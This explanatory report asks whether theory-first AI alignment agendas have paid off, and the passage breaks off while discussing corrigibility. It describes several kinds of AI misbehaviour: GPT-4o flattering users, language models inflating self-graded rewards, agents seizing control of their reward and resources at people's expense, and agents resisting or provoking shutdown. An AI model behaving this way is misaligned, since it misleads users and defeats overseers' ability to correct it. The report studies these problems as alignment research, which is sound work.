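# Did trying to understand intelligence first help AI alignment?

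## What the question asks and how to judge an answer

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is highly capable. Most people who do this work start from the AI that companies already build and try to improve its behaviour with known machine-learning methods, an approach called prosaic alignment. The founders of several other research programmes held that nobody could make advanced AI safe without first understanding intelligence. They tried to understand it by working out the mathematics of an ideal agent, designing a mind from parts, or studying the brain and perhaps copying it. The question is whether these programmes, called "understand-first agendas" here, have helped anyone to align an AI.

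Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals that people call "alignment". Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is of a system that is cleverer than people and hides its aims from them. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, among researchers worried about takeover. The ideals can conflict. For example, training a model not to make things up improves its reliability, but someone who fears takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent. The definition used here covers reliability and takeover but not social effects. Including takeover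 matters for fairness, because much understand-first work grew out of that worry, and a result can be relevant to it without improving current chatbots.

### How AI systems learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a chess program, learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is calculated by a reward function. It then adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Usually it tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below one, so that later rewards count for a little less. The part of the agent that picks actions is its policy. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, so that a chess program can tell a good position from a bad one long before checkmate. Researchers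 call a design that trains the policy and value function together "actor-critic". Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the results of actions and so allows planning. People still have to decide what the reward function should be, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour nobody had in mind.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. In pre-training, developers have the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning,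 the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and receives scores for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main sources for these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores reflect human preferences. People compare the model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they will favour. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, replaces that reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

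Developers often repeat training stages. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model famous for its step-by-step reasoning, was trained by imitation, then reinforcement, then imitation of its own best outputs, then reinforcement again, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of a training run in *Olmo 3*. Their model has 32 billion weights. Pre-training, on about 5.5 trillion tokens plus some shorter stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine more. At two dollars per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million. Developers need a great deal of engineering to follow this recipe, but they don't need a theory of what intelligence is.

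### The two tasks

Alignment involves two tasks, and a research programme could help with either. One is value specification, which means stating or teaching what an AI system should aim at. This is hard because training always optimizes a proxy for the true objective, and a model can get better at the proxy without getting better at what people wanted. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) breaks this proxy down into a scoring rule and a choice of data.

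OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, but a thumbs-up shows only that a user was pleased. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combined changes, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

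Oversight is the task of checking what an AI system is doing and why, by inspecting its behaviour, its reasoning or its internals. For example, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff looked for the cause. They first found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had given higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because later training reused the model's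 own outputs. Finding the cause took months, and by then GPT-5.5 had already started training.

A word count can detect mentions of goblins, but it may not detect a model's aims and plans. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less and less. This is one reason for interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity.

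Real failures tend to involve both tasks. The flattering GPT-4o came from a badly chosen reward, but it also got through OpenAI's review: the standard evaluations and a small user trial went well, no test measured flattery, and the company overrode some expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. The distinction is still worth keeping because completing one task would not complete the other. A developer with a perfect statement of human values would still need to check whether the AI had adopted them, and being able to read the AI's thoughts would not settle what to ask it for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows the distinction from the economics of employers and employees, where problems arise when the AI has the wrong objectives or when the AI and the people it serves have different information. Anthropic's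 *Alignment* page divides that team's work in much the same way, into "Alignment training" and "Evaluation and oversight".

### Five families of agenda

Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics to work out what an ideal reasoner would believe and do. Builders of cognitive architectures specify a fixed design of memories, modules and control cycles intended to produce general intelligence. Researchers on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect somebody to build AGI from learning algorithms similar to the brain's, and they study those algorithms to find out what goals such a system would develop. Supporters of whole brain emulation (WBE) hope to copy a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. Researchers in NeuroAI for safety use data and methods from neuroscience to train or inspect AI systems.

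Brain-like AGI is easy to confuse with WBE. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of a series by the researcher Steven Byrnes, distinguishes them: a brain-like AGI shares the brain's main algorithmic ingredients, but need not share its individual neurons or anybody's personality. The families also differ in how firmly they hold the premise. It is close to a founding belief for agent foundations, while many NeuroAI researchers present the brain as one source of help among several.

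A short chronology:

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders start what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in order to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Around 2003 it turns to alignment instead.
- 2005: Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets out AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.
- 2008: Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom publish a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Ben Goertzel and colleagues launch OpenCog, an open-source cognitive architecture.
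- 2013: MIRI makes agent foundations its main focus.
- 2017: Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method that becomes standard RLHF. MIRI shifts its main effort to more engineering-heavy research.
- 2022: Byrnes publishes his series on brain-like AGI. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: MIRI moves policy and public communication ahead of research.
- 2024: A group of neuroscientists and AI researchers publishes a roadmap with seven proposals for using neuroscience in AI safety.
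- 2025: Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks and turns to more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues announce in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).
- 2026: Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at a full account of how models work, describes a similar shift.

### The test of payoff

All these programmes produced something, but this report counts only transfer, which occurs when work on value specification or oversight uses a result or method that came from studying intelligence. The payoff test gives each contribution one of four grades.

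- (a) A method in practical use. People who build or check AI systems rely on it in their work.
- (b) An effect shown only in experiments.
- (c) A problem statement or an impossibility result that other researchers use.
- (d) Knowledge of brains or agents that has no use yet in alignment.

The letters classify results by kind of use, not by merit. A proof that some approach cannot work gets a (c), though it may save more trouble than a minor tool that gets an (a). An (a) also doesn't mean that a method has made any AI safe. Training on human feedback would clearly get an (a), yet it helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as scores on tests of honesty.

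Two further checks test the understand-first premise itself, since a programme can be useful even if its founding idea is wrong. The first is whether the contribution would have come without the premise. The best evidence is what other people did. If engineers with no interest in theories of mind reached the same result at about the same time, the premise deserves little credit. The second is whether the contribution came from a general theory or a narrow tool. The premise is that insight into intelligence will be useful, but a statistical technique devised for brain recordings may be very useful in AI without anyone having understood the brain.

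Some researchers in the field already judge research by its use. Smith and colleagues now choose problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, and measure their progress by empirical feedback. Lindsey favours work that will probably affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The payoff test is more lenient than either of these standards because it sets no deadline and gives credit for experiments and theorems.

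The grading can still be criticized for penalizing people who prepare early. *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* points out that Enrico Fermi had worked out control rods before starting the first nuclear chain reaction, and argues that a safety solution ten or twenty years ahead of AGI would be better than one that arrives just in time. Byrnes also sees hardly any overlap between making LLMs safe and making brain-like AGI safe. If that is right, a sound result could be graded (d) for years and then turn out to matter enormously. This is a serious objection, and it is why (d) includes the word "yet". The grades describe what had happened by the end of 2026, and they cannot measure the value of a result that depends on a kind of AI nobody has built. But a request for more time is more convincing from an agenda that is two years old than from one that has been running for twenty.

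To illustrate the test, suppose a laboratory spends ten years studying how crows hide food, believing that a theory of crow planning will reveal what any planner wants. The work produces three results. The first is a theory that predicts crows' behaviour very well, but no one in AI has found a use for it, so it counts as (d). The second is a student's proof that an observer who sees only where a crow hides its food cannot tell whether the crow is saving for winter or misleading a rival. AI researchers begin to use the proof when they argue about what behaviour can reveal about an agent's aims, so it counts as (c). The third is a program that marks when a pattern of activity changes in brain recordings, which a technician wrote to avoid checking them by eye. An AI company runs the program on the internal activity of its language models to alert staff when a model switches plans, so it counts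 as (a), for oversight.

The crow laboratory has done rather well if we look only at its grades. But someone would probably have written the program anyway, since engineers write similar ones for heart monitors, and it would work just as well if the theory of crow planning were false. The proof is better evidence that studying crows mattered, because the student arrived at it by asking what crows want, although someone who studied poker players might have arrived at it too. The laboratory did help alignment, but its success is weak evidence that a theory of planning had to come first.

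## The claim that a theory of intelligence has to come first

The case for understanding intelligence first rests on a short argument:

1. Advanced AI will work by principles that nobody yet knows.
2. Nobody can make a system safe without knowing the principles by which it works.
3. So researchers must find the principles before anyone builds advanced AI.

People have meant two different things by the claim that a theory of intelligence has to come first. Some thought engineers could not build advanced AI without first discovering how intelligence works. Others feared that engineers might well build it by trial and error, and then be unable to explain why it worked. The success of large language models is strong evidence against the first view, but it is not evidence against the second.

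### How its supporters put it

The best-known statement of this claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI and set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth works at an institute that studies how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot could point the craft at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth replies that nobody can sketch a path to the Moon even for a simplified rocket, and that steering fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough. Her institute is therefore studying how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. She knows that real rockets won't be fired from cannons, but she thinks anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

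The cannonball stands for MIRI's mathematical puzzles about idealised agents, and the Moon landing for an AI that does what people want. Beth might give a design an 85% chance of working under the best conditions if someone can explain rigorously why it should work, but roughly 0% if it merely sounds plausible. This is the safety premise in its strongest form, and the dialogue offers little argument for it. Readers side with Beth because they already know she is right about rockets, but her opponents dispute that AI resembles rocketry in this respect.

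Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave a more explicit account in MIRI's *2018 update*. He called the aim of the work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, Soares wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which any student can now learn. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" still needed similar work. For example, a program that plays Go seems harmless partly because it reasons only about a board, and some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world. But he could not say precisely what "reasoning about the real world" means.

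Soares did not think anyone needed these concepts to build AGI, since evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people came to want ice cream and invented birth control. He took this as a warning that training a neural network might likewise produce a capable system with aims quite different from the ones its developers trained it for. His version of the claim therefore needs only the premise about safety. It also means that if engineers can build AGI without a theory, theorists have to develop one first.

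MIRI had made a weaker claim in its first technical agenda, in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* states the belief that theoretical research "will make it easier to design aligned smarter-than-human systems". That is much easier to defend than Beth's 0%, but it isn't a reason to put theory first, because plenty of other work might make the job easier too.

Johannes Mayer, in *Goal*, wants to build the AI as well as the theory. He proposes that researchers design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of growing them through training. The algorithms would stay fixed, and only the system's world model would change as it learned. Because people would understand the program, they could reason about what it would do and give it one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind. Mayer is currently studying how a program could extract useful concepts, such as "tree",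 and useful actions, such as "grab object", from what it observes.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AGI, answered Mayer with a dilemma. If programmers have to type in facts such as "tires are black", they will never finish. If the program learns such facts for itself, it will fill up with entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483", and nobody will know which entries stand for the things people care about. Mayer replied that even a program of the second kind would be a great advance on neural networks. He argued that somebody who understood the algorithm could restrict what it learned, perhaps keeping human psychology out of the world model, or could limit how far ahead it searched for plans.

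Byrnes objected that an algorithm that can work out how an engine works can also work out how people work. Limiting its search helps only if dangerous plans take more search than useful ones, and nobody knows whether they do. He also pointed out that people already write today's learning algorithms in readable code and understand them. Nobody can read what those algorithms have learned, and the same would be true of Mayer's system. Byrnes compared a network of 100 million weights with five million lines of code containing a million nonsense variable names, and judged the code only slightly easier to read.

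He also worried that a good enough explanation of how intelligence works would let people build it. Mayer's algorithms, if they worked, would probably need far less computing power than current methods, so many more people could run them. Mayer's answer was to "try super hard" not to leak the code.

DeepMind's founders had a different reason for starting with intelligence. They planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran the company, had a doctorate in neuroscience and expected studying the brain to help with the first step. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) gave replay as an example. When a rat rests after running through a maze, its brain repeats the sequence of activity from the run. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, likewise stored some of its past experience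 and learned from it again later. The paper predicted that neuroscience would become "indispensable" for questions such as efficient learning and imagination. The plan assumed that AI needed principles nobody had yet found, but its aim was to make AI capable, and someone could accept it without considering safety.

### Building AI without new principles

Paul Christiano had written papers on agent foundations himself, but in November 2016 he argued against both premises. He considered "prosaic" AGI, the source of the term "prosaic alignment", which is AGI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in Ngo 2026, *What just happened?*). He put the chance of such AGI at more than 10%, without claiming it was likely, and thought that was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. If prosaic AGI came, it would probably come early,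 when there had been the least time to prepare. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later. Waiting would not help much either, since by definition the builders of prosaic AGI would not discover any deep new idea on the way.

Christiano admitted that nobody could yet write code for any known approach to alignment, but he thought MIRI was far too confident that prosaic AGI could not be aligned. To show that a problem has no solution, you have to rule out every possible solution, and he judged the existing arguments nowhere near rigorous enough. If the arguments were right, it would be vital to know, because the world would then have to rely on agreements about what to build.

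Others had already begun to take this approach. Five months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, had listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. Two of them were how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursued its objective, and how to stop it from earning a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers could start on these problems with the systems they had.

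RLHF, the training on human comparisons described earlier, came out of the same circle. Christiano went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). According to Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, researchers first used human feedback to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments. They then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Christiano and others had meant RLHF as a step towards "scalable oversight", a set of schemes for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. In one scheme, debate, two AI systems would argue in front of a human judge. Ngo thinks that, to a first approximation, the move from RLHF to scalable oversight never happened.

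OpenAI reported that the labellers it hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. In their judgement, feedback improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did.

The result is weaker evidence about alignment than about usefulness. Ngo relays a caution from Beth Barnes, another researcher, that the model was trained on labellers' preferences and so probably looked better to labellers than it really was. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from RLHF, because InstructGPT was also trained to imitate good answers. Ngo says the larger model was too, which would make the comparison a fair test of RLHF, but in the sentence he quotes, OpenAI calls that model only "GPT‑3". This matters because Christiano has since argued that imitation alone would have given ChatGPT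 much the same effect.

The labellers only had to say which answer they liked better, and nobody involved had to say what intelligence is. The study of minds had contributed much earlier. Hassabis and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning began with psychologists' theories of how animals learn, which machine-learning researchers then developed in their own way. That idea was useful, but it wasn't the kind of theory that Yudkowsky and Soares were asking for.

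AI built in this way has kept getting more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that AI is still improving exponentially on many measures, and perhaps a little faster recently, as people start to use AI to develop AI. Ngo thinks Christiano's guess about how AI would develop has come true. He writes that the field is much closer to AGI and that "we haven't learned any fundamentally new things about intelligence in the process".

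Some people who had expected AI to need ideas from the brain have changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said on an October 2023 panel at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) (2023) at MIT that for fifty years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but "I no longer really believe that". He still credited neuroscience with the basic idea of a neural network. Hassabis, on the same panel, largely agreed. He said that a few years earlier people would have doubted that a machine could form abstract concepts without a body or a simulated world to learn in, but training on the internet had turned out to be another way. He thought neuroscience could still contribute ideas, for example on memory, but that its influence had perhaps peaked. This is good evidence about DeepMind's original plan, since Hassabis had strong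 reasons to want the brain to matter.

### Making AI safe without a theory

Defenders of the necessity argument can reply that being able to build something without a theory doesn't mean you can make it safe without one. For quite a while, for example, steam engines worked well but frequently exploded and killed people, according to *How hard a problem is alignment*. Soares would add that he never expected ignorance to stop anyone from building AGI. He saw rapid progress as bad news because it left less time to find a theory, and in 2018 he wrote that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by how fast machine learning was progressing.

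Current alignment methods are imperfect. Windows on Theory reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the rules their developers wrote for them, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

Still, imperfect methods can be useful. The history of steam engines partly supports the premise that nobody can make a system safe without knowing its principles, but it also counts against it, since inventors had come up with the safety valve long before anyone had a science of thermodynamics. OpenAI counted words and compared rewards to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Engineers were also lucky in a way few theorists had predicted. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, which reduces the need to instil those values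 by trial and error. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, says there that such a model "understands human values fairly innately now". A model can understand values without adopting them, so this doesn't settle the matter, but developers no longer have to find a way to write human values down before a machine can grasp them.

The best defence of the premise is that some mistakes can't be undone. Engineers could learn from a boiler explosion because most of them survived to build the next boiler. But a method that has worked on weaker AIs may fail on the first one capable of taking control from people, and there may be no next attempt. This is Beth's point about steering fins. Prosaic alignment is most vulnerable to this argument because, as *My research agenda and work* observes, its practitioners assume that the AI they will need to align will be like current AI.

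This defence suggests that a theory would be valuable but doesn't show that one is necessary. Other precautions might work, such as increasing capability slowly enough to test each step, or not building the most dangerous systems. A theory could also fail on its first real trial, just as a practical method could. Beth's figure of roughly 0% for everything short of rigorous reasoning is still an intuition. Christiano objected in 2016 that nobody had come close to proving it, and that remains true. But nobody has shown that prosaic methods will work on an AI far more capable than people, either.

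### Ngo's third option

MIRI and Christiano disagreed about almost everything here, but Ngo thinks they both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as something you would use to build an aligned AGI from scratch. He points out that companies could instead build AGI without understanding it, and researchers could then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. Ngo suggests that Christiano missed this because he thought of building AGI and aligning it as separate steps, whereas developers apply alignment techniques throughout training. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion, because people can easily read it as a prosaic way of aligning AI when Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI.

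Ngo's option is the most defensible form of the understand-first view. The success of LLMs does not count against it, and it does not require theorists to outdo the AI companies at building AI. It also requires less than the original argument, because the theory only has to arrive before the AI becomes too dangerous to correct. Ngo says this is why he is now excited about agent foundations. But he gives no example of anyone who has aligned a neural network this way, so for now it is a reason to do the research rather than something the research has achieved.

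He also charges that people on the other side, who called their work "alignment", did a great deal to make AI more powerful. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei justified training larger language models in significant part by saying that alignment research needed them, and then led the scaling up of GPT-3. Colleagues described WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because a model that can look things up should be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of it, and one person from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At Anthropic, which Amodei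 went on to lead, researchers built a general assistant to have something to align.

In an earlier post, discussed in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo calls one of the underlying errors "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that contributing to it hardly matters, and so help to bring it about faster. One argument of this type, about "overhangs", was that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that its supporters applied it to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit the pace.

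The facts in this history are more convincing than the motives Ngo reads into them. He was there for some of it, but he often relies on his memory and on what colleagues told him. He also reports that Christiano denied having supported scaling up GPT-2, which complicates the story. A simpler explanation is that capabilities were easier to improve than alignment, and that making a model follow instructions was bound to make it more useful. Other companies might have done the same a little later. Ngo answers that the most likely rivals were also led or staffed by people who said they cared about alignment, each expecting the others to go ahead. Even so, he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

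RLHF clearly earns an (a) on the payoff test for value specification, since developers use it in practice, but none of the credit belongs to an understand-first agenda. If Ngo is right, RLHF may also have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. That would count seriously against the prosaic researchers, but it wouldn't show that a theory of intelligence was the only alternative. Ngo credits MIRI with more restraint, because in 2018 it chose to keep its new research secret by default for fear of advancing capabilities. That policy also meant that outsiders could neither check the secret work nor use it to align anything.

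## Mathematical theories of the ideal agent

Researchers in agent foundations study ideal agents, which often have unlimited computing power and make the best possible use of what they observe. They hope that studying such agents will reveal problems that any sufficiently capable AI would have. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### AIXI

AIXI is a reinforcement learner that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, except that some computer program could generate them. It considers every such program, gives more weight to shorter ones, discards those that its experience contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line:

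aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers only those programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

- aₖ is the agent's action in cycle k, and m is the last cycle of its life.
- oₖ is what the agent then observes, such as a camera image, and rₖ is the reward that arrives with it.
- q is a program that might be generating the agent's world. U is a universal computer, which runs q on the agent's actions and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow.
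- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. If two programs both fit the agent's experience and one is three bits shorter, it gets eight times the weight.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before choosing the next.

No computer can run AIXI. Calculating the last sum requires identifying which programs reproduce the agent's history, but some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all. A computer could add each program's weight once that program matched the history, and its estimate would approach the true sum from below, but it could never determine how large the remaining error was.

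Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the usual version of AIXI, which plans over an unlimited future, is harder to compute than Hutter's 2012 article had claimed. That article had put AIXI among the incomputable problems for which a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has. No program can do this for the usual version, both because it may never establish whether two actions are exactly tied and because the standard formula counts only futures in which the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by rewriting the formula and accepting any action within a small margin of the best.

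Researchers have built much weaker approximations of AIXI. One learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI itself also has a flaw, because its starting weights depend on the choice of universal computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that with a bad choice, AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

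For alignment, the more important limitation is that the formula doesn't specify what the reward should be. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expected people to supply it, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI is a theory of how to pursue an aim, so it doesn't directly help with value specification. It has been more useful for showing what happens when people try to convey their aims through a reward.

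### Seizing the reward

In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and asked how it would behave in society, including whether it would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its own reward system. He thought it probably wouldn't, because doing so would kill it and it would lose its future rewards, but he referred readers to a paper that had argued otherwise.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Reward is one of those inputs, so a reward maximiser can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. The expected average reward from using the box is more than p. The expected average reward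 from not using it is less than pr + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the agent cannot earn more than 1. The agent will therefore start using the box when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations can also use the delusion box to fake those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs can use it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has reason to leave the box alone, because the box would cut it off from things it has yet to learn. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than full proofs.

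They also answered Hutter's point about death. If the environment can alter the agent's code, then in the special case they analysed, a reward maximiser with a delusion box has exactly the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to survive. The reward maximiser already has the maximum reward, so its only remaining danger is being changed.

By 2022 Hutter was giving similar warnings. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent cannot learn from observation whether a reward is a message about something good or is itself the good thing. Cohen and Hutter explained this in The Decoder with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, whose task is to maximise it. The agent's experience fits equally well with its reward being the number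 on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives that number as its reward, which gives it a reason to control what the camera sees. More energy would always help it protect the camera from asteroids or meddling humans, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people without the energy they need to live.

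The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen and Hutter consider plausible. The agent must plan far ahead, have no strong built-in bias about which theory is right, and be able to experiment without losing much and to gain that much power. They ask researchers to look for designs that break these assumptions. AIXI also differs from the systems that companies train, because it maximises reward by definition, whereas training may leave a language model with habits or aims unrelated to reward itself.

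*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simple version of the problem on two small language models. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In one condition, a model graded its own answers, and the grades were its reward. When one of the models summarised news articles this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. Models also inflated their grades when the grades did not affect the reward, though by less. On summaries, these grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward.

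This fits Ring and Orseau's argument but is only a weak test of it. Training raised the reward, as it was set up to do, and the models did not have to plan or even represent the fact that they controlled their own reward.

Theorists have also tried to repair AIXI. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a design meant to remove the agent's motive for hijacking its reward. The design relies on an intractable algorithm, and the hope is that someone will later transfer its safety features to a tractable AI. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic version of AIXI that sometimes hands control to a safe "mentor". Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations because it cannot rule out low rewards there.

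### MIRI's agent foundations

In Hutter's 2003 article, the agent and its environment are two machines that exchange messages and cannot read each other's memory. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It runs on chips that people can unplug, it is much smaller than the world it has to model, and it may rewrite itself or build a successor. MIRI's researchers called the resulting puzzles "embedded agency". Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who set them out in 2018, asked how an agent should choose when it is part of what it is predicting, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can stop its own parts from working against it, and how it can pass its aims on to a successor cleverer than it is. People face this last problem when they build advanced AI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state AIXI's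 supposed failures as an embedded agent precisely and to prove that they occur.

An embedded agent also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Standard probability theory doesn't help much, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody could find the proof in a lifetime. In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published a criterion, called logical induction, for reasoning well under this limitation. It uses an imaginary market in which each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner sets the share prices, which are its probabilities, and revises them every day as proofs come in. The reasoner satisfies the criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

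This condition guarantees that, in the long run, the prices converge and become consistent with one another. If a fast program can generate a series of provable statements, their prices approach a dollar, often long before the proofs are found. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this distant digit is a 7" approaches ten cents. The reasoner also comes to know roughly what its own probabilities are, and to trust the ones it will have later. Garrabrant's group gave an algorithm that satisfies the condition, but it is far too slow to use, and the guarantees don't specify how soon any particular belief becomes reliable.

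MIRI's 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and three co-authors, addressed a problem closer to engineering, which was how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI has one utility function, N, for its normal work, and another, S, that rewards shutting down and takes over when somebody presses a button. The AI has reason to keep people from pressing the button if it expects more utility from N, and to make them press it if it expects more from S.

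The paper examined a proposal of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference, in which the designers compensate the agent exactly for being switched off. They add to S a correction equal to E[N | no press] − E[S | press], where E means the expected value. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's total expected utility is then

p · (E[S | press] + E[N | no press] − E[S | press]) + (1 − p) · E[N | no press] = E[N | no press].

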